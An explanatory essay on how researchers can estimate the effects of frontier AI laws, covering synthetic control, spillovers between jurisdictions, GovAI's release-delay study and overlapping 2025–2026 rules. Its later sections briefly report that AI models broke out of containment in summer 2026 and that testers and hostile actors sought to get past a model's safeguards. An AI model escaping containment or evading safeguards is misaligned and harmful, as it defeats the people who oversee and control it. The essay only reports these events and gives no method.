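The classic application is *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller. California adopted a large tobacco control program, Proposition 99, in 1988. Smoking was already falling across the country, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the program's effect. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller instead built a synthetic California from 38 other states, leaving out those that had adopted large tobacco programs or steep cigarette tax increases. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

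To check whether chance could explain the gap, researchers run a placebo test, in which they pretend that each of the other states in turn adopted the program and build a synthetic version of that state. In Mendez's *Synthetic Control in Stata*, California ranks first among the 39 states. If every state had been equally likely to adopt the program, the p-value would be 1/39, or 0.026. Abadie and colleagues had 38 comparison states and, according to Mendez's *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata*, 19 years of data from before the program took effect. A third Mendez tutorial, *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, uses the same data with Nevada as the only comparison state, and the resulting estimate cannot be distinguished from noise.

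Abadie and colleagues and the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, set out conditions for using the method. As with difference-in-differences, the policy must not affect the comparison units, and the "before" period must end before anyone reacts to the policy. The treated unit must lie within the range of the others, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. The outcome should also depend on the matching variables in a roughly linear way. The match must hold over many periods to suggest that the same forces drive both series, since a short match may be an accident. Abadie and colleagues recommend against using the method if the fit is poor.

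A sample of four jurisdictions or twelve developers would fail several of these conditions. For example, Anthropic had the highest of SaferAI's framework scores, so no weighted average of the other eleven developers' scores can equal it. The closest possible match is OpenAI alone, which is subject to the same California law. A rule aimed at the most advanced developers will often cover companies that have no close match among the others.

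A short history causes a different failure, in which equally good matches give different estimates. Suppose a covered developer ran 20 tests in the only year on record before a rule, while three uncovered developers ran 10, 20 and 30. The second uncovered developer matches the covered one exactly, but so does the average of the first and third. The next year, the uncovered developers run 12, 26 and 50 tests, and the covered one runs 32. The estimated effect is 32 − 26 = 6 with the first match and 32 − 31 = 1 with the other, and the data don't favor either estimate. With eleven possible comparison developers and two or three years of records, many sets of weights could fit equally well.

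Some methods rely on comparisons over time instead of a large comparison pool. They check whether the gap between the treated unit's actual and predicted outcomes after the rule is unusual compared with the gaps in earlier periods. Alvarez and colleagues explain that this works with few comparison units but requires a long record and errors that behave the same way throughout. With T periods, one of them after the rule, the p-value is at least 1/T. Twenty months of monthly data would therefore be just enough to reach 0.05, if testing practices had stayed stable throughout. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has only three annual averages, compiled in different ways.

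### When the data include every developer

Textbooks usually explain p-values in terms of sampling. In a poll of 1,000 voters, the p-value reflects the chance that another 1,000 would have answered differently. The twelve developers that have published safety frameworks are the whole population, not a sample. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) called such datasets "apparent populations" and questioned whether conventional tests make sense for data that nobody could collect a second time.

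A purely descriptive question doesn't need a p-value when the data include every developer. If covered developers ran an average of 32 tests last year and uncovered ones ran 18, the difference is 14. A causal question still involves uncertainty, because even a complete dataset doesn't show what covered developers would have done without the rule. Abadie and colleagues make the same point about states. Even with perfect state totals, we can't be sure that the comparison group shows what would otherwise have happened.

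We can interpret the p-value here by treating either the assignment of the rule or the outcomes as random. The first approach suits an experiment but not a law with a revenue threshold. Alvarez and colleagues trace the second to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who argued in 1944 that a whole population can count as a sample because the people in it could have made different decisions. On this view, the p-value describes how often a gap this large would appear if the rule did nothing and the same developers could repeat the same year with different launch delays, resignations and test failures. This interpretation is sensible, but nobody can observe the repeated years. Conley and Taber's method uses the other developers as a substitute, so it matters a lot whether those developers are alike.

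Such a p-value would also provide little evidence about the rule's effect in other years. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of a treatment that works only if it rains. Data from one treated unit in one year can show the effect with rain or the effect without it, but not the average of the two. Similarly, an incident-reporting law might change a developer's conduct a great deal in a year with a serious break-in and hardly at all in a year without one.

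### Bayesian estimates

Berk, Western and Weiss suggested Bayesian analysis as an alternative. The researcher first specifies a prior, which describes how plausible different effects are, and then updates it with the data. The result is a probability, such as a 73% chance that the rule increased testing. Interpreting it does not require imaginary repetitions, and it has no lower limit like 1/J.

Suppose that the data suggest an effect of 6 tests with a standard error of 5, and that the prior is a bell curve. The updated estimate is then an average of the prior's center and the data, each weighted by one over its variance. A skeptic who expects no effect, give or take 3 tests, gives the prior a weight of 1/9 and the data a weight of 1/25:

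updated estimate = (0 × 1/9 + 6 × 1/25) / (1/9 + 1/25) ≈ 1.6

| Prior belief about the effect | Updated estimate | Chance that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: 0, give or take 3 | 1.6 | 73% |
| Nearly neutral: 0, give or take 20 | 5.6 | 88% |
| Optimist: 6, give or take 3 | 6.0 | 99% |

All three people saw the same data, but with so few developers, their estimates depend mostly on their priors. If the standard error were 1 instead of 5, the skeptic's estimate would be 5.4 and the optimist's 6.0, and their disagreement would hardly matter.

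A Bayesian analysis also needs a standard error. With one treated developer, the analyst must either estimate it from the untreated developers, as Conley and Taber do, or assume it. More elaborate models estimate an effect for each developer and pull the estimates toward a common average, but they need a further assumption about how similar the developers are. Bayesian methods mostly make such assumptions explicit rather than removing them. This still helps a legislature, because an analyst can show how skeptical a person would have to be beforehand to doubt that the law worked. If moderately skeptical and moderately hopeful people still disagree after seeing the data, the data are not enough to settle the question.

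## How one jurisdiction's rule changes conduct in the others

None of these methods, Bayesian or otherwise, corrects by itself for a comparison group that also responds to the rule. Statisticians call this problem interference, and it is common in policy research. *Causal Identification under Interference* (2026) lists well-known studies where it is plausible, including Card and Krueger's comparison of New Jersey with Pennsylvania, because workers can commute across the border and firms can move. Researchers often have reason to hope that such spillovers are small, but frontier developers sell nearly the same model everywhere, so a rule may have almost as much effect abroad as at home.

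### How much of the effect disappears

Suppose that one market requires developers to have outside experts test new models, and another market does not. Without the rule, the share of releases tested would have changed by g percentage points in both. The rule adds τ points where it applies, and a share s of that effect, or sτ, reaches the other market. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

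(g + τ) − (g + sτ) = (1 − s)τ

The common trend g cancels, as it should, but so does the part of the effect that both markets share. In this invented example, nothing would have changed without the rule, so g is zero:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market with the rule | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| Market without the rule | 40% | 67% | +27 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +3 |

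The rule added 30 points at home and 27 abroad, so the spillover share s is 0.9. The study's estimate is the 3-point difference, a tenth of the true effect. Even that difference might well go undetected, since detecting a gap of 3 points takes roughly a hundred times as many releases as detecting one of 30.

A researcher who knew s, the share of a rule's effect that also occurs in the comparison jurisdictions, could recover the true effect by dividing the estimate by 1 − s. But nobody knows s precisely enough to do this. An estimate of 3 points implies a true effect of 15 points if s is 0.8, 30 if it is 0.9 and 60 if it is 0.95. The division also multiplies the margin of error, so if s is 0.9, an estimate of 3 ± 2 becomes 30 ± 20.

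Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. If developers met the rule by moving testers away from the other market, and testing there fell to 35%, the estimate would be 35 points instead of 30. In general, the estimate includes any spillovers that units under the rule receive from one another, and subtracts the average spillover onto the comparison units (Butts 2021, *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers*). According to *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025), some economists argue that they know the direction of the spillover and present their estimate as a lower bound. That is reasonable if the rule changes testing in the same direction in both markets, but a lower bound of 3 points would give a legislature very little information about a rule that added 30.

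Adding comparison markets does not isolate a rule's effect if the rule may also change conduct in those markets. Suppose testing rises by 30 points under the rule, by 27 in market B and by 20 in market C. The rule may have caused all of these increases, or testing may have been rising by 20 points everywhere anyway, with the rule adding 10 at home, 7 in B and nothing in C. The data would be identical in both cases. *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference* (Wei, 2026) shows that, in general, comparisons can reveal how much more a rule affected one place than another, but not whether it caused a change common to all of them.

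To learn more, researchers need outside knowledge about how large the spillovers could be. Wei tries this with an Arizona law that required employers to verify that their workers could legally work. An earlier study had reported that the law cut the targeted group's share of the state's population by 1.5 percentage points, but some migrants who avoided Arizona may have settled in the comparison states. Wei assumed that the law's total effect on those states was at most one, two or four times the size the group would have had in Arizona without the law. Even under the tightest limit, the data were compatible with either an increase or a decrease in the group's share of Arizona's population. Such a limit would be harder to set for AI rules, because a developer can apply a new testing policy in every other state, while a person who leaves Arizona can live in only one.

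Synthetic control can make the error worse because it may give the most weight to the units that the spillovers reach, as Cao and Dowd point out in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019). A synthetic OpenAI, for instance, would probably rely heavily on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete for the same customers. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) considers forecasts as an alternative to comparison units. A forecast made only from data before the rule can't contain spillovers, but it needs a long and stable record, which frontier developers don't have.

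The 3-point estimate is still useful for predicting what the other market would gain by adopting the same rule now. If that market responded in the same way, testing there would rise from 67% to 70%. Its legislators would be wrong, though, to conclude that the original rule had raised testing by only about 3 points.

Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy (2025), in *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States*, describe a similar problem in research on gun laws. On average, a third of the crime guns that federal agents traced in a state between 2010 and 2019 came from outside it. Buyers can bypass a strict state's law by getting guns elsewhere, so the law looks less effective than it would if every state adopted it. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy conclude that the movement of guns between states limits how well states can serve as Brandeis's "laboratories", and worry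 that legislators will discard policies that would work nationwide.

A state law is less effective when people can bypass it, and its effect is harder to measure when it also changes conduct in the comparison states. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy think such spillovers are less likely for guns, because the states that tighten their laws were mostly strict already and supplied few guns to others. Frontier AI laws probably face both problems. Californians can download models from developers that California's law does not reach, and the law can change models that Texans also use.

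### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how rules spread across borders comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on standards elsewhere. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets out Bradford's conditions:

- The EU market is large enough that companies want to sell there.
- EU regulators have the expertise and authority to write and enforce demanding rules.
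- They choose standards stricter than those elsewhere.
- The regulated business is inelastic, meaning that companies cannot easily move it away from the EU.
- It is also non-divisible: keeping a separate version for the EU costs more than applying the EU standard everywhere.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies a similar list to the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. It distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change what they offer outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Governments may do so because they expect EU rules to be good, because the EU promotes its rules in international bodies, or because it rewards their adoption through trade rules. They may also do so because companies already comply worldwide, so a matching law would add little to those companies' costs.

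De jure spread, in which another country passes a similar law, is easier for researchers to handle because the law has a date, after which they can stop counting that country as untreated. There is no such record when a company quietly extends its EU testing policy to the rest of the world.

A law may also cover foreign companies directly. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* classes this as a separate kind of Brussels effect. A Californian developer that sells its model in France has legal duties under the AI Act, so it belongs in the treated group, but a comparison of European with American companies would put it in the control group.

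Siegmann and Anderljung thought both kinds of spread were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for products such as medical devices, and for requirements about risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They expected a weaker effect for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. The proposal then had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but they suggested that developers of these models might build in EU requirements so that customers' products would comply by default.

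### What developers can vary by market

How easily a developer can limit its response to Europe varies greatly among the Act's duties, while the size of the EU market and the capacity of its regulators are the same for all of them.

Training is the hardest activity to divide, since it produces one model for everyone. A developer could instead change something fundamental early on and then maintain two versions in parallel, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". Even a rule meant to protect local people can change a shared model for everyone. The DPC, Ireland's data protection regulator, lists changes Meta made to its plan to train AI on users' public posts. Meta offered an objection form throughout Europe, which made no difference to Americans. It also updated how it removes identifying details and filters its datasets. If Meta trains one model for all its users, those filters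 affect the model everywhere. Meta could also withhold the model from Europe, which would leave users elsewhere unaffected.

The effects of testing for dangerous capabilities are also hard to separate by country, because the results apply to a model wherever it is used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the model's launch in June 2026. Anthropic then released the model worldwide. If the British testers found a flaw and Anthropic fixed it, French and British users benefited equally, so comparing the two countries would show no effect from the UK testing.

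Developers can easily write different documents for different jurisdictions, but anyone can read a public one. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and people in Boston can download those summaries as easily as people in Brussels. A study of whether the public can see a summary would find the same change in both cities. Confidential filings, such as the incident reports that California collects, can differ by jurisdiction. Neither kind of document spreads to other jurisdictions if developers don't produce it. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that 20 summaries were missing when EU enforcement began, and criticized some of the others for leaving unclear which models they covered.

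Product features are the easiest to confine to one market. A company can switch off voice or image functions for European accounts without retraining its model. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services or making separate European versions.

The value of s for a law like the AI Act therefore depends on the duty. It is probably close to 1 for duties that change training or capability tests, and may be close to 0 for duties that change a feature. Researchers can compare markets most reliably on features, but frontier AI rules mainly concern testing and risk management.

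### The case against a Brussels effect

Many scholars doubt that the AI Act will have the global influence of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Crum describes this influence as "not as apparent as before", when the EU was regulating online shopping and social media, and gives three reasons why AI is different. Its risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital products. Companies may welcome regulation because it helps customers trust them, so the EU need not force it on them. And the AI market may be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. This last reason is weaker for frontier models, which a handful of companies make, than for the many products built on them.

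Other sceptics Crum reviews expect companies to avoid the Act's requirements or separate their EU operations, expect the technology to outpace the law, or think overregulation will drive innovation out of Europe. Politics has also made the Act less likely to spread. The second Trump administration has opposed enforcing EU digital rules against American companies, and in February 2025 the US and the UK declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, which echoed many of the Act's concerns.

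These are good reasons to doubt that the Act will become the world's standard, but interference can occur even if it doesn't. One developer applying its EU testing policy in the United States is enough to spoil a comparison of the two markets, even if no other government copies the law. Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect, experimentalist governance, would also cause interference, because independent regulators would watch one another and copy what seems to work. CSIS describes something similar in frontier AI, where governments and companies have influenced one another's rules. That may be a sensible way to make policy, but the comparison jurisdictions keep changing in response to the one under study.

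Siegmann and Anderljung note that EU rules can affect conduct abroad only if they are stricter than others in some respect. A duty that only repeats what developers already do will change conduct neither abroad nor in the EU. A lack of spillovers is therefore not evidence that a comparison has found the rule's true effect.

Data the Thomson Reuters Foundation published in July 2026 seem to support the Brussels effect. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the Foundation examined 2,973 companies around the world, and only 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That 47%, which made the headlines, amounts to roughly 96 companies, or about 3% of the dataset. About a third of them were American. The Foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

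Some of these 96 companies may not be examples of voluntary spread. The Act applies to organizations whose AI systems people use in the EU, wherever their headquarters are, and many of the American companies that cited it do a lot of business there. The figures also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the companies adopted their frameworks because of the Act or added a reference to it in frameworks they already had.

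A company can cite a law without changing its conduct. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the dataset draws on public disclosures and survey answers, so it mostly records what companies wrote. Even in writing, only 12.4% of companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would happen. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of companies in the Foundation's data conducted no AI impact assessments. The data also cover all kinds of companies, from banks to hospitals, and do not show whether OpenAI or Google tests its models differently in the United States because of EU law.

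### An order that shut a model down worldwide

The clearest recent case of interference is a US export control order. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export controls. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The government feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities.

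The order did not restrict access for Americans, but they lost it too. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. This explanation comes from a company that opposed the order, but the order and the shutdown are not in doubt. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

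Suppose a researcher had used American users to estimate how the order affected foreign users' access to Fable 5. Access fell from 100% to zero in both groups:

(0 − 100) − (0 − 100) = 0

The estimated effect is zero, although the order had cut off every foreign user. In the notation above, s equals 1.

This depended on how much time Anthropic had and what kind of customer it was serving. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could restore access for these organizations, which it knew, but Fable 5, which it sold to the general public, remained unavailable. With months of warning, Anthropic might have found a way to check the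 nationality of ordinary users. Rules that take effect at once may therefore change conduct in other jurisdictions more than rules that give companies time to build separate systems.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter that Anthropic developed while working with US officials. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported method of getting around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Programmers in Berlin got a somewhat different product because of a dispute in Washington. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter legislation than the EU. This effect came from a Commerce Department letter to a single company, without new legislation.

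Other developers would not have been a safe comparison group either. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it was initially limiting its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It might have done so even if the government had not acted against Anthropic, but using it as the untreated comparison would have meant assuming that it was free to release its models as usual.

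### States that experiment on outsiders

The order showed that a national government can affect people it did not mean to regulate. Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that a state has no right to do this, because the Constitution bars states from projecting their laws into other states. He says that calling a law an experiment creates no exception if the experiment includes people outside the state, who did not vote for the legislators who wrote it. He cites the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who said the bill would protect people across the country and the world, and treats such statements as tacit admissions that the state is regulating beyond its borders.

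Frazier concedes that the legal doctrine is unsettled. Courts and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution contains the ban on states regulating beyond their borders, and few accept the extreme view that the ban covers any state law with effects elsewhere. That view would forbid almost any state law about an online product.

If the courts rejected Frazier's argument, researchers would still have no unaffected state for comparison. If the courts accepted it, states could regulate only what developers can change for one state's residents, such as a notice or an age check. These laws would be much easier to evaluate because other states would be unaffected, but they would not cover training and capability testing, which matter most for catastrophic risk. Frazier would prefer companies to do more of the experimenting, partly in regulatory sandboxes, where they operate under flexible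 rules and share what they learn with regulators.

### Release dates, which do differ

Developers can easily choose when to launch a model in each market, so release dates are one of the few outcomes that visibly differ between markets. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, studied these dates in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026). It checked whether each of 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 reached the EU and the UK as early as the US.

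The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which became available in the web app 71 days late, although EU developers could use it through the programming interface at the same time as Americans.

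GovAI then looked for the cause of each of the 68 delays it counted. A model that was late in both markets apparently counts twice, since the percentages work out to about 41 delays in the EU and 26 in the UK, which matches the total after rounding. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the delays mainly to regulation. It points to other causes for nine, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The other three are in neither group. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video faced more trouble than text models.

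GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or other regulations had caused delays. This is weak evidence that the AI Act will never cause delays, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year period studied, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

### How reliable are the causes?

GovAI assigned causes by judging which explanation best fit the public sources. Much of that evidence comes from companies, which have reasons to shape it. A company that opposes a law benefits from blaming it for a delay, and few companies want to announce that they have run out of computing power. Luo's *Meta announces withholding its latest AI model from the EU* reports that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation when it said in 2024 that it would withhold a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU. That explanation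 may have been entirely true, but it was also useful for Meta to give to European legislators. GovAI could also miss delays that regulation did cause, since a company worried about an investigation may prefer to give no reason.

Identifying regulation as the main cause of a delay also doesn't show how much of the delay it caused. If a model had both a legal problem and an unfinished German version, removing the law might have brought its launch forward by a day or by three months. GovAI says regulation was the primary cause in these cases but not necessarily the only one.

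The comparison between the EU and the UK is stronger evidence because it does not rely on what companies say. The same developer chose both release dates for each model, so a chip shortage or a late training run would delay both releases. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Meta's multimodal Llama fits this explanation well, since the company planned to release it in the UK.

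The gap of four percentage points suggests that enforcement and uncertainty matter, because delays should be about equally common in both markets if the text of the law were their only cause. The gap does not measure the effect of data protection law as a whole, because both markets have such a law. The gap between the UK and the US comes closer to measuring that effect, but those two markets differ in many other ways.

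The difference between the EU and the UK may have other explanations. English-language products need no translation for the UK. Companies also often blame late launches on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. And four points is only about 15 releases out of 375, all from four companies. If Meta's lawyers decided once to keep image models out of the EU, that decision could account for several of the 15.

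Interference can affect even this comparison. A company that treats Europe as one region may delay a UK launch because of EU regulators, which would shrink the gap between the UK and the EU. GovAI also measures each date against the US launch, so if a company holds back a model everywhere until its European lawyers approve, the dataset shows no delay.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests that companies may have built better compliance teams as they became more commercial, and that regulators may have clarified their rules. In the first five months of 2026, it found no delays in the EU or the UK among publicly released models. But in those months developers released several other models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organizations. These models do not count as delayed in Europe because the American public cannot use them either, so the fall in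 recorded delays may partly reflect a change in how companies release their most capable models.

Release dates show when people get access to a model, but not whether it is safe. A delay may give a developer time to fix a dangerous flaw, or it may only keep Europeans waiting for a model that was already safe. GovAI's method could show within a few years whether enforcing the AI Act delays models in Europe, but not whether the Act makes them safer, because any improvement to the model itself would probably reach Americans too.

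## Rules and shocks that arrived at the same time

When a rule changes a developer's conduct everywhere, researchers have little choice but to compare its conduct before and after the rule. They have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the same months, including other rules taking effect.

| Date | Rules, and federal moves against state laws | Other changes |
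|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| July 9, 2025 | SB 53's author adds its disclosure duties | |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties begin for new models | |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders challenges to state AI laws (11th); New York's governor signs the RAISE Act (19th) | |
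| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect (1st); the Justice Department creates a task force against state AI laws (9th) | |
| March 27, 2026 | New York's governor signs the final RAISE text | |
| April 2026 | The Justice Department joins a suit against Colorado's AI law (24th) | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected organizations |
| May 29, 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 | |
| June 2026 | A House draft would block state laws on AI development (4th) | Trump sets up voluntary government access to new models (2nd); export-control order (12th) |
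| July 6, 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Developers begin disclosing break-ins by their models; the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| August 2, 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin | |
| September 2026 | California's governor orders new safety rules | Subscribers sue four developers |
| November 2026 | California publishes next steps on mandatory standards | Advocacy groups sue AI companies |
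| January 1, 2027 | The RAISE Act and the first parts of SB 315 take effect | |
| Throughout | | New customers and investors |

A single law can have several plausible starting dates. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act six months before the governor signed it (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*), and the final text came three months after that (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). Published sources can also disagree about when a law took effect. CSIS says that SB 53 applies from January 2027, but National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that it took effect on January 1, 2026, with only some provisions following a year later. A researcher who relied on the CSIS date would count a year of regulated conduct as unregulated.

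The federal government also made it uncertain whether the state laws would last. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*), and the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a team to do it. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, but names SB 53 among the likely targets. The Commerce Department was supposed to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, but had still not published the list when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In June, the House draft proposed blocking state laws on model development for three years (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate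 AI* (2026)).

A company that gave SB 53 an even chance of surviving had less reason to hire staff to comply with it. If developers responded weakly in early 2026, they may have done so because they doubted the law would last. The same law might have had a larger effect without the federal campaign.

### Claude Mythos and other explanations

Suppose a developer doubled its tests of its models' hacking abilities in May 2026. The EU duties had applied for nine months and SB 53 for four, so either might explain the increase. But in April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Any competitor might have responded by testing its own models more thoroughly, whatever the law required.

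The federal response gave developers another reason. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary program that gives the government access up to 30 days before launch (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Meanwhile, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Agencies had to design the voluntary program by August 1 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), the day before the EU's enforcement powers began.

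California passed SB 53 months before Mythos, so Mythos did not prompt the law, but its timing makes the law's effects harder to isolate. In studies of later federal rules, Mythos is a confounder, an event that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the House draft, cited Mythos's hacking abilities as her reason for supporting it. If Congress passed a similar law and testing then rose, Mythos would have contributed to both.

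Similarly, the break-ins of summer 2026 gave developers an obvious reason to improve their containment. They also led California's governor to revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's plans for mandatory standards followed in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems cited OpenAI's case, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

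Other pressures affected what companies said about safety. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that started wording its safety claims more carefully might have been responding to either the subpoenas or the law. Two lawsuits put opposite pressures on developers. One accused four of them of illegally coordinating to slow AI down (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)), while the other sought to make AI companies freeze their models (AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026)). Banks that buy AI services and funds that invest in AI developers may also ask for the same risk assessments that a law requires.

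### Why two rules can give one estimate

The developer and its test counts in this example are invented, but the rules' dates are real. A 1 means the rule applied when the developer released the model.

| Release | EU duties | SB 53 | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 38 |

A researcher who wants the effect of each rule might write

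tests = a + b₁ × EU + b₂ × SB 53 + error

where a is the number of tests without either rule, and b₁ and b₂ are the two effects. But the EU and SB 53 columns are identical, so the equation reduces to

tests = a + (b₁ + b₂) × EU + error

The average rose from 20 tests to 32, so the joint effect, b₁ + b₂, is 12. The data fit equally well if the EU added 12 tests and California none, if California added all 12, or if the EU added 20 and California removed 8. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. More releases from the same two periods would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between the EU and California.

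Only a release between August 2025 and January 2026 can separate the effects of the two rules. Suppose the developer ran 20 tests on a model released before both rules, 24 on a model released in November 2025, and 32 on a model released after both. The estimated effect is then 24 − 20 = 4 tests for the EU rule and 32 − 24 = 8 for SB 53. Both estimates depend on the November release. If three of its tests were for a voice feature that no other model had, the correct figures are 1 and 11.

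Only the May release came after Mythos. If the researcher adds a column for Mythos, the estimated effect of SB 53 falls from 8 to 26 − 24 = 2, and the estimated effect of Mythos is 38 − 26 = 12. The researcher is now estimating four numbers from five releases, and cannot tell whether the May model needed more tests because of Mythos or because it was unusually good at hacking. Part of the 12 may also be due to SB 53, if the law made developers take the news about Mythos more seriously.

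The equation also assumes that the effects of the two rules add up. CSIS finds the same four elements in every regime it compares: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. If either rule alone would have made the developer adopt all four, SB 53 would appear to have no effect, because the EU duties came first. But if the EU later repealed its duties, SB 53 might keep those practices in place. To learn what SB 53 does alone, a researcher would need models that it covers and the EU duties don't, such as those a developer keeps out of Europe.

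### Which date counts as the start

Companies may change their conduct before a rule binds them, which economists call anticipation. Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 53's main disclosure duties in July 2025, almost six months before they took effect (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). A developer that expected the bill to pass could have started writing its safety framework then.

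Companies may also wait to comply until they expect a penalty, in which case the effect appears only with enforcement. The EU duties applied for a year before the European Commission gained the power, in August 2026, to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking them. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it was already receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them during that year, and it planned to continue those discussions after August.

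California's enforcement has no such clear starting date. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). In February 2026, he was still building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that by late September his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could reasonably have felt more at risk in September than in January, even though the law had not changed.

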